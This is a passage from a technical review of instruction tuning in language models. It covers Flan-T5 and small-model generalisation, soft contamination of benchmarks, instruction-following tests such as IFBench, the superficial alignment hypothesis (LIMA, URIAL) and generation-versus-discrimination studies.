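FLAN's tuning had hurt models of 8 billion parameters and below, which suggested that the method needs large models. T0 soon cast doubt on this, since a 3-billion-parameter version also improved. Super-NaturalInstructions tested a still smaller model, T5-large, which has under a billion parameters. After tuning on all 757 tasks, it scored 48.0, slightly more than untuned GPT-3's 45.0. A 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on 128 tasks scored about the same, at 48.4, so a wider range of tasks made up for a smaller model.

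In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google used more tuning tasks and larger models. Their Flan-T5 models came in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of model families, gives the number of tuning tasks as 1,836. According to a summary by Elshabrawy and colleagues, tuning helped several kinds of model, including T5 and the much larger PaLM (tuned as Flan-PaLM), and the Flan-T5 models did better than earlier versions of T5. Smaller models therefore benefited too, though larger tuned models generally still performed better.

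It is still unclear why FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model got worse. Sanh and colleagues suggested two differences from their own model that could explain it. Theirs was built on T5, which was pretrained to fill gaps in text, and their prompts were more varied. The encoder experiments fit the first explanation. Elshabrawy and colleagues tuned their encoders and several text-generating models on the same data. On XNLI, a multilingual entailment test where guessing scores 33%, the encoder mDeBERTa reached 47.8% with 276 million parameters. The text generators Qwen2, with 500 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with 2 billion, stayed at about 34%, and even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 reached only 42.1%. Size doesn't explain the differences between encoders either, since XLM-R base is about as large as mDeBERTa but reached only 35.3%.

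But a small model that succeeds at one new type of task won't necessarily succeed at others. On XWinograd, which asks what pronouns refer to, mDeBERTa scored 54.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 84.0%. The researchers attribute the low score to the tuning tasks, few of which had much to do with pronouns, but the large generative models were tuned on the same tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation. Those models probably learned more of the skill in pretraining.

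### Why clean tests are now hard

Some text on the web already contains tasks with their answers. Sanh and colleagues pointed out that lists of trivia questions with answers are exactly what one would use to train a question-answering model. Similarly, many forum users label their sarcastic comments by ending them with "/s". A model pretrained on forums may have been trained on thousands of labelled examples of sarcasm before its developers choose any tuning data.

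Tuning collections also reuse one another's data. Flan-T5's training data include material from T0's collection and from Super-NaturalInstructions, which contains many entailment datasets. Flan-T5 has therefore been trained on entailment, which was an unseen task type for T0, so a new entailment dataset tests only whether Flan-T5 generalises to a new dataset, not to a new type of task.

Some developers now include instructions in pretraining too, as the Olmo 3 team did near the end of pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes an experiment in using them from the start. The researchers converted each pretraining document into about three instruction-answer pairs on average, then pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on up to 300 billion tokens of these pairs. These models have no base model trained without instructions to compare them with.

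Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much test material appears in training data as semantic duplicates, which are items worded differently from a test item that still teach a model enough to solve it. They searched all of Olmo 3's public post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They converted each text into a vector that represents its meaning, retrieved the closest matches to each test problem, and used a language model to classify whether the matches were duplicates.

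The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the Olmo data contain another function that does the same with different variable names and a different method. Olmo's own overlap filter would have removed only 5.8% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. The team also found that the reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of about half of the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, an error the Olmo developers have since corrected.

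Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the judging model missed some duplicates and the search covered only part of the data. But false positives would inflate the figures. The team checked up to 100 matches per problem in each of five datasets, or up to 500 pairs per problem. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates, and its errors were independent, 500 such pairs would produce at least one false duplicate for more than 99% of problems. In a check against human labels, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. A second model reviewed the accepted pairs to reduce these errors, so the 100% figure depends heavily on how well that review worked.

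The researchers also tested whether training on duplicates of test problems raises scores. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the untouched half. Training on texts that were only similar to the problems barely changed accuracy. Accuracy on a related detective-story test stayed flat, though Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on that test. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real data, accuracy on the untouched half still rose by 10 to 11 points. The experiment was a simulation, because the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

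Spiesberger and colleagues call such improvement shallow generalisation, because it extends to new items in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. In sarcasm detection, for example, a model would improve on new tweets from the same collection but perhaps not on headlines. A model can legitimately learn how to flatten a list from ordinary code, but an exercise on flattening lists is then no longer an unseen task.

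### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

Reversing the rule for answering partly avoids this problem. A model may have been trained on thousands of labelled film reviews, but probably on far fewer requests to swap the positive and negative labels. If it can label the reviews correctly under the usual rule but doesn't follow the reversed one, the failure isn't due to an inability to classify reviews.

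Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tried this with five tuned Qwen3.5 models. They asked each model either for the usual answer or for a changed one: an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate:

failure rate = (items right under the usual instruction that get the same right answer under the changed one) / (items right under the usual instruction)

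If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and then gives the correct answer to 60 of those 80 when told to answer incorrectly, its failure rate is 75%. The 20 questions it couldn't answer in the first place don't count. The table shows averages over three phrasings of each instruction, in percent:

| Parameters | Reading questions: accuracy | Reading questions: failure rate | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: failure rate |
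|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 93.6 |
| 2 billion | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 billion | 90.6 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 36.8 |
| 9 billion | 92.8 | 25.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 | 4.2 | 92.0 | 8.6 |

The 2-billion-parameter model was better at the reading questions than the smallest one but slightly worse at following the changed instruction. The two abilities were even more clearly separate on film reviews, where accuracy varied by less than 10 points across the model sizes while the failure rate fell from 94% to 9%. In arithmetic, the smallest model also lacked competence, solving only 8.7% of the problems in the MultiArith dataset. On the same dataset, the 27-billion-parameter model failed to double its answer 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

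Farajidizaji and Raina's method made the instructions harder to follow than they would be in a chat. In the multiple-choice and sentiment tests, they turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and compared only the probabilities of the permitted first tokens. A model had to find the right answer and choose a different one in a single prediction, which may explain some failures. But picking options at random would fail only about 25% of the time on the reading questions, so the 98% failure rate shows a strong tendency to do the familiar task.

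Wording mattered a great deal at intermediate sizes. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57.3% across the three phrasings, with a standard deviation of 47.5, so one phrasing must have worked nearly every time and another must have nearly always failed. The study covers only one model family, so the size at which models begin to comply may well differ in others.

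### Precise constraints

Other tests combine an ordinary task with a rule that a program can check. IFEval has 25 kinds of rule, such as a limit on length or a required keyword, and by 2025 models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained for those particular rules. They built IFBench, which combines 58 new kinds of rule with 300 user prompts withheld from public release. One rule requires a response to contain two statements for every question it asks. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

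Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a live leaderboard, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. It is unclear how much of this rise comes from generalisation, because the 58 rules and the programs that check them are public, and developers may have trained models on rules that were unseen in 2025.

Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for satisfying IFEval's rules and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The training helped with unseen rules, but the model still broke most of them. Even a familiar rule could be harder to follow when its numbers were unfamiliar. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models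 trained on that range.

The training also made models follow instructions more closely but do the task itself less well, the opposite of the small Qwen models' failure. Tülu's score on the chat test AlpacaEval fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The response repeated the keywords over and over and never solved the problem.

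A Qwen2.5 base model given the same training, with no other post-training, scored 53.7 on IFBench but only 15.3 on a test of school arithmetic. To restore the balance, Pyatkin and colleagues gave Tülu an extra reward when a separate reward model rated the whole answer highly, and a penalty when it did not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped back to 30.

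## Whether tuning teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones

Tuned models do better than their base models on many tasks they never trained on, but researchers disagree about why. Some think tuning teaches a general skill of reading a description of a task and carrying it out. FLAN's results fit this view, since tuning on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions, barely changed its scores. Others think the base model already has the abilities, and tuning mainly gets it to answer in the format and manner of an assistant. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis. In its definition, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people.

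Both accounts allow that pretraining matters a great deal. They differ in what they predict:

| Situation | If tuning teaches a general skill | If tuning selects a format and manner |
|---|---|---|
| The tuning set is very small | The model learns little, because the skill takes practice on many kinds of task | The model does nearly as well as with a large set |
| The instructions in the tuning data are missing or uninformative | The training mostly fails | The training mostly works, provided the responses look right |
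| The base model lacks a skill | The model may manage the task anyway by working from the description | The skill stays missing |

### How far a small tuning set goes

Zhou and colleagues tested the first prediction by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples to produce a model called LIMA. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems, and rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had received preference training.

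LIMA's original training set contained no multi-turn conversations. In ten test conversations, 45.2% of its replies were excellent, and 15 of 42 failed. After the team added 30 dialogues to the training data, 76.1% were excellent and only one of 46 failed. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to hold a conversation, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to do so in pretraining.

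When the LIMA team tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve its answers, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. This is consistent with the Super-NaturalInstructions result, where performance kept rising with the number of tasks but extra examples of the same task soon stopped helping. Careful selection may also matter less than LIMA suggests. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets, and GPT-4 and PaLM-2 rated the results above those of curated sets. Model judges tend to favour long answers, though, so some of that advantage may come from the judging.

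Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a prompt instead of tuning. The 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three example questions with answers in an assistant's style. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its official tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter base Llama 2 also scored higher than its tuned version (4.74 against 4.67), but the 7-billion-parameter base Llama 2 scored lower than its tuned version (4.33 against 4.47). Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and work as an interactive agent might still require tuning.

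The idea of doing without tuning came from an analysis of which words tuning changes. The team had the tuned Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base model ranked each chosen token given the same preceding text. The chosen token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that tuning made much more likely were often words like "However", "Thank" and "cannot", while facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

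This is weaker evidence than it looks, because at each position the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. A few different tokens can also matter a great deal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

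### Copying the manner without the knowledge

Most of these results depend on which answers people or models preferred. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such preferences can be misleading. They tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

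The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, given the same prompt again, 83%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout.

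Training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions raised the same base model's score from 20 to 27. The model may have learned some facts, but it may also have learned to give short answers. The test requires an exact match, so a chatty reply can be marked wrong even when it contains the right answer. For the same reason, the fall from 20 to 15 doesn't prove that the model had forgotten anything. However, training on a large amount of general conversation closed none of the gap in knowledge, while scores rose steadily with the size of the base model, which supports the superficial alignment hypothesis.

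Practice on a particular task is another matter. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) examined errors in mathematics and in questions that require several steps of reasoning. Improvements in style and formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning kept improving with more. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

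P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to the results. If b were 10, for instance, doubling performance would take about 1,000 times as many examples. The study also found that post-trained models could learn and use facts from after the end of their pretraining data. The hypothesis therefore describes the manner of an answer better than it describes reasoning, at least if "superficial" means that a few examples are enough.

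### Tuning with poor instructions, or none

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) tested whether tuning teaches models to follow task descriptions. Kung and Peng stripped the meaning from the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions, leaving only the permitted labels for classification tasks and no definition for tasks that require writing. A 770-million-parameter T5 model trained and tested this way scored almost as well as one given the full definitions. In a separate experiment, putting wrong answers in the worked examples shown during training did almost no harm with up to 50 training items per task, and only a little with 200.

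They also compared the tuned models with a program that picks a permitted label at random. The program got 42.6% of classification items right, and a model tuned on one item per task got 43%. The untuned model got 12.8%, largely because only 27% of its outputs were permitted labels, compared with 97% after tuning. With 200 items per task, accuracy rose to 52%. So about 30 of the 39 points gained could have come from learning to answer with a permitted label and guessing which one.

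However, Kung and Peng's prompts still contained two solved examples, and a model can often infer the task from those. FLAN's prompts contained none, which may be why removing the instructions lowered its performance so much more. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a wide range of requests, also depended more on the definitions. Without them, its score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, though its classification accuracy fell by only about three points.

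Hewitt and colleagues removed instructions from the training altogether. They tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models on the responses from the LIMA data, with an empty string in place of each instruction. They also tuned the models on single, narrow tasks. A language model then compared each result with the same base model tuned on LIMA in the usual way, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality:

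| Tuning data | Llama 2: win rate (%) | OLMo: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School arithmetic problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model tuned only on poems could write a passable answer about how US states got their names. The arithmetic-tuned model answered ordinary questions in prose, but often ended with four hash signs and a number, like the solutions it was tuned on. Only the chess-tuned model failed, answering nearly everything with a chess game.

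To explain this, the researchers tested whether base models already match responses to instructions. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response to some other instruction. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time and its tuned version 77.4%, while the figures for OLMo were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model can therefore assign a higher probability to the right answer than to a wrong one without producing either, because it assigns a still higher probability to text that isn't an answer.

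Very simple changes were enough to make a base model answer some instructions. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the Llama 2 base model's next-token probabilities by those from three handwritten rules. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words and symbols. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons against the tuned model, though many of its answers were poor.

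*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* found that training only on the prompts often improved instruction following over the base model, though not always. The basic ability to follow instructions therefore seems to come from pretraining, and many kinds of tuning can bring it out. Instruction tuning still won about 57% of comparisons with response-only tuning, and the instruction-tuned model in these tests had trained on only about 1,000 examples, far fewer than a current assistant.

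### Measuring whether an instruction matters

Hewitt and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and varied the response. This has the drawback that long responses have low probabilities whatever they say, so a short irrelevant answer can beat a long relevant one. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, keep the response fixed and vary the instruction. For an instruction I, an input X and a response Y, a language model writes K other instructions that someone might plausibly give for the same input, without seeing the response. The score is

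TSS = log [ p(Y | I, X) / ( (1/K) Σ_k p(Y | I_k, X) ) ]

Suppose the input is the passage about Valery Polyakov's 438 days in space, the instruction is to give the number of days, and the response is "438". A model might give this response a probability of 0.8 under the true instruction and 0.002 on average under alternatives such as "Write a headline". The score is ln 400, or about 6. Now suppose the instruction is "What did Polyakov do?" and the response is "He spent 438 days in space". This response fits "Summarise the passage" just as well. If its probability is 0.02 under the true instruction and averages the same under the others, the score is 0, and the example teaches a model almost nothing about the difference between the two requests.

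Kadasi and colleagues computed the scores with base models of about a billion parameters, so a high score means the model connects the instruction with the response before any tuning. A low score is harder to interpret, because the instruction may be uninformative or the model may be too weak to use it. The score also depends on how plausible the alternatives are. A second version, TSS++, therefore compares the true instruction with the alternatives that fit the response best, and adds a term that favours fluent responses.

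The researchers used the scores to choose tuning data for three small models from three datasets. The clearest success was Llama 3.2 tuned on the 45% of the Alpaca data selected using TSS++. Its scores on four benchmarks totalled 147.3, compared with 139.4 after tuning on all the data. But across the nine combinations of model and dataset, a specificity score produced the best result in four and a random subset in three. With only 5% of the data, the best method beat a random subset by an average of 0.7 points on the four-benchmark total. A gain that small could be due to chance, because the best method was picked from several after the tests.

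The measure may be more useful for deciding between the two accounts than for choosing data. Scores on unseen tasks should rise markedly from the base model to the tuned one if tuning teaches models to use descriptions, but only a little if it mainly changes how they answer, because the base model would already be able to use descriptions.

### How much information tuning has to add

The superficial alignment hypothesis was hard to test partly because nobody had said exactly what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

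C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model with parameters θ, the length becomes C(T_δ | θ). This length includes any prompt, training examples or extra parameters the program needs to adapt the model, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

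Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones, which set an upper limit on its length. They tried compressed prompts, compressed sets of training examples and small sets of added parameters. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from below 30% to 72.2% on school arithmetic problems. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. In English-to-French translation, about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Pretraining was essential, since the smaller Olmo's best arithmetic score was 1.1% with random parameters, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

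High performance sometimes required a large program, though. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best arithmetic score, 58.4%. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. However, SmolLM3's post-training included training data for this test, which may explain part of the gain.

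Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use their definition to answer critics. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* objected that performance keeps rising with more examples. The new definition allows for this, because a task can need little information for 70% accuracy and far more for 90%. Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning is not superficial, because training only a model's output layer isn't enough for it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that such training is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and that other methods get higher scores with shorter programs.

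These answers make the hypothesis clearer but harder to refute, since the researchers decline to say how short a program or how high a score it requires. A short program also doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The rules of a new card game might fit into 500 bytes, and a model that reads them could then play a game it had never seen, which would be a good example of the general skill in the first account. The experiments show that adaptation often needs little new information, but this is compatible with either account when the information describes the task.

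### Adding a skill or using it more reliably

Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from supervised tuning and chat. The strongest objection is that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards does something different. Olmo's sevenfold improvement in competition mathematics came after supervised tuning, mostly during reinforcement learning. Format alone is unlikely to explain this gain, because making an answer more polite or better organised doesn't solve the problem.

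But the model may already have been able to solve many of these problems occasionally. Olmo's training strengthens only answers that score above their group's average, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight answers in the group are wrong. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about an 8% chance of finding at least one solution in a group. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is below 0.1%. The training therefore begins by making existing successes more frequent. It could still build new skills over many steps, because each improvement may help the model solve harder problems, and the model may combine methods it learned on different problems.

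One way to separate the two possibilities is to let the earlier model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 200 independent attempts. If the later model solves on its first attempt what the earlier one solves within 200, the training has mainly made an existing skill more reliable. That can be very useful, because a user won't read 200 answers to find the good one. If the earlier model fails in many thousands of attempts, even with helpful examples in the prompt, a new skill is the better explanation.

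Lucky guesses complicate this test. When the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program guessing at random has a 63% chance of hitting it within 1,000 attempts, so the reasoning needs checking as well as the answer. It also helps to check whether a small amount of tuning on the same kind of problem brings the earlier model up to the later one's level. SmolLM3's arithmetic results may reflect a new ability, since no program the researchers found lifted the pretrained model above 58.4%, while the post-trained model reached 82.8%. But these results don't isolate the effect of checkable rewards, and a better program might exist.

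### Predictions for judging where a text came from

Judging provenance is a good test of the two accounts if authorship labels are as rare in tuning data as they seem. If tuning teaches a general skill of carrying out described tasks, a tuned model should be able to judge who wrote a text from the request alone, much as FLAN judged entailment without having trained on it. It should also outperform its base model, even when the base model gets solved examples, and improve as the tuning covers more kinds of task.

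If tuning mainly selects a format and manner, the base model's knowledge limits how well the tuned model can judge a text's origin. The base model should already assign different probabilities to texts of different origin, and a good prompt or a few labelled examples should bring its accuracy close to the tuned model's. Where prompts and examples don't help, tuning on summarising and translating shouldn't help either. The tuned model might learn only to reply "human" or "machine" in the right format while doing no better than chance, like Kung and Peng's model trained on one item per task.

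A tuned model may give a wrong answer because its general skill doesn't extend to provenance, because the base model knows nothing useful, or because the base model holds information that tuning never taught it to use in an answer. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show which account is right. Comparing the answers with the probabilities and internal states of both models can help tell these explanations apart.

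Recognising its own writing is especially hard for a tuned model because it acquires much of its style after pretraining. Supervised tuning makes responses in that style more probable, so the model should find text like its own unusually easy to predict. But the training doesn't teach it to answer "I wrote this" when text is easy to predict, so implicit recognition could improve without explicit recognition. A model tuned on ChatGPT's conversations also learns ChatGPT's tone and use of lists, and a judge that relies on these features would attribute the model's writing to ChatGPT.

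## Judging answers compared with producing them

A language model that judged answers better than it wrote them could improve with little outside help by writing several answers, picking the best and training on its picks. The idea is appealing because people usually find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Developers already do something similar with a second model. The Olmo team, for example, had GPT-4.1 rank responses for preference training.

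Judging an answer may also be easier than producing one for a language model. Some problems, such as sudoku, are hard to solve but quick to check. A verdict is also shorter than a written answer, so there are fewer tokens where the model can go wrong. But pretraining mostly gives a model practice at producing text rather than judging it. And for plain facts, checking may be no easier, since confirming that a treaty dates from 1648 takes much the same knowledge as supplying the date.

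### The generative AI paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that models may reverse the human pattern. A person who can write an expert summary can nearly always tell a good summary from a bad one, but a model trains directly on expert writing and might learn to reproduce it without that understanding. For a task t, their hypothesis is

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

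where g is performance at generating, u is performance at understanding, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand noticeably better.

The team used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension, common sense and entailment. Crowd workers marked answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with human-written reference answers, as correct or incorrect. The models and the workers then tried to pick the reference answer from a list. At least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at selecting them on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on seven.

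Scores for writing a summary and for picking the correct one from a list can't be compared directly. Many summaries of an article can pass as correct, but only one option in the list counts, and how hard it is to find depends on the other options. GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high. A selection score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the wrong options were to rule out.

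West and colleagues also questioned the models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. Both GPT models had gone through post-training, and the study included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning widens or narrows the gap between how well models write and how well they judge writing.

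### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared base and tuned models, and scored generation and selection on the same set of answers. For each question, a model first writes several answers. The generation score, S_gen, is the average score of an answer picked at random from that set. The model then sees the whole set and chooses the best answer, and the discrimination score, S_disc, is the average score of its choices. The measure is the difference:

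DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

Suppose a model writes four answers to each of three arithmetic problems. All four are correct on the first problem, one is correct on the second, and none is correct on the third. S_gen is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 41.7%. If the model picks the correct answer to the second problem, S_disc is 66.7% and DG-DIFF is +25 points. If it picks a wrong one, S_disc is 33.3% and DG-DIFF is −8.3 points. Its choices on the other two problems make no difference, because the candidates there are all correct or all wrong.

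A small DG-DIFF can therefore mean that the model judges badly or that the answers it chose between were similar. The researchers made the second more likely by sampling at a fairly low temperature, which keeps the model close to its most probable answers.

They tested 14 models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended requests (MT-Bench). Five of the base models also had a tuned version in the study. These are their GSM8K scores, in percent, with DG-DIFF in points:

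| Model | Base: S_gen | Base: S_disc | Base: DG-DIFF | Tuned: S_gen | Tuned: S_disc | Tuned: DG-DIFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 | 8.6 | −0.6 | 20.4 | 17.6 | −2.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 16.8 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 22.8 | −5.5 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0 | 46.2 | +2.2 | 42.5 | 36.6 | −5.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 38.6 | 35.0 | −3.6 | 76.9 | 77.9 | +1.0 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 77.7 | 78.8 | +1.1 | 92.2 | 92.8 | +0.6 |

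The base LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points by choosing among its own answers, while its chat version lost 5.9 and would have done better picking at random. LLaMA-3 8B improved with tuning, from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.0. Across all four tests, tuning had no consistent effect on DG-DIFF, which was higher in the tuned version in seven of the 20 pairs, lower in 12 and the same in one. Jiang and colleagues had expected tuning to help, because instruction-tuning collections usually contain many classification tasks. The tuned versions had also had preference training, so the results don't show the effect of supervised tuning alone.

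DG-DIFF also does not measure how good a model is at either task. On TriviaQA, it rose from −16.9 for the base LLaMA-2 7B to −0.1 for the chat version, even though the chat version scored lower on both tasks. DG-DIFF rose because S_gen fell further, from 37.1% to 16.1%, while S_disc fell from 20.2% to 16.0%. On GSM8K, tuning raised LLaMA-3 8B's discrimination score from 35.0% to 77.9%, but DG-DIFF rose by less than five points.

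Only two gains in the study were statistically significant, both on TriviaQA: 3.2 points for the base LLaMA-2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5. The scoring may explain some of the losses, since a reply that named no valid option received the worst candidate's score, but such replies were usually under 5% of the total. Giving the LLaMA-2 chat models two or three times as many solved examples helped only sometimes. Making the wrong options easier to rule out had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced the wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, the models chose far better than chance, much as GPT-4 had with off-topic summaries.

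In *Direct-Inverse Prompting*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2024) objected that the models in that study had seen only final answers. They gave models five of their own solutions with the full working and asked which were correct. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.7% for a single attempt to 57.4%, and the tuned LLaMA-3 8B's rose from 21.6% to 27.5%. But five solutions also show which answer is most common. Choosing the most consistent answer reached 54.7% and 26.7%, so agreement between solutions could account for most of the gain. For GPT-4, choosing the most consistent answer did slightly better than asking which solutions were correct.

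The verdicts were also inconsistent. Ahn and colleagues asked each model separately which solutions were correct and which were incorrect. GPT-4's two replies contradicted each other on 37% of MATH problems, and LLaMA-3's on 97%. MetaMath, a model tuned narrowly to solve mathematics, scored almost zero because the researchers couldn't extract a choice from its output. That score doesn't measure its judgement, but it does suggest that broad instruction tuning helps a model give a usable verdict.

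### The Flan exception

Two models in Jiang and colleagues' study did gain clearly from choosing between answers. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, improved by 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA. Flan-UL2, with 20 billion, improved by 4.2 and 4.8. Both models' scores changed very little on arithmetic and open-ended requests.

The researchers suggest that the pretraining objective may be responsible. Next-token prediction resembles writing an answer, whereas T5 and UL2 learned largely by filling in gaps in text. They caution that the models' pretraining also differed in other ways.

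Google had also tuned both models on many classification tasks. The original FLAN data even included prompts that ended with a list of permitted answers, which is close to what the discrimination test requires. The LLaMA chat models had different tuning data and also went through preference training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the pretraining objective from that of the tuning. Testing T5 before its Flan tuning, and a next-token predictor tuned on the same tasks, such as Flan-PaLM, would start to separate them. If Flan-PaLM also gained several points by choosing, the tuning data would be the better explanation.

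### Checking puzzles and checking facts

Other researchers measure the benefit of judging by letting a model filter its answers instead of picking one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this benefit the generation-verification gap. With a filter that accepts or rejects each answer, it is

gap = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

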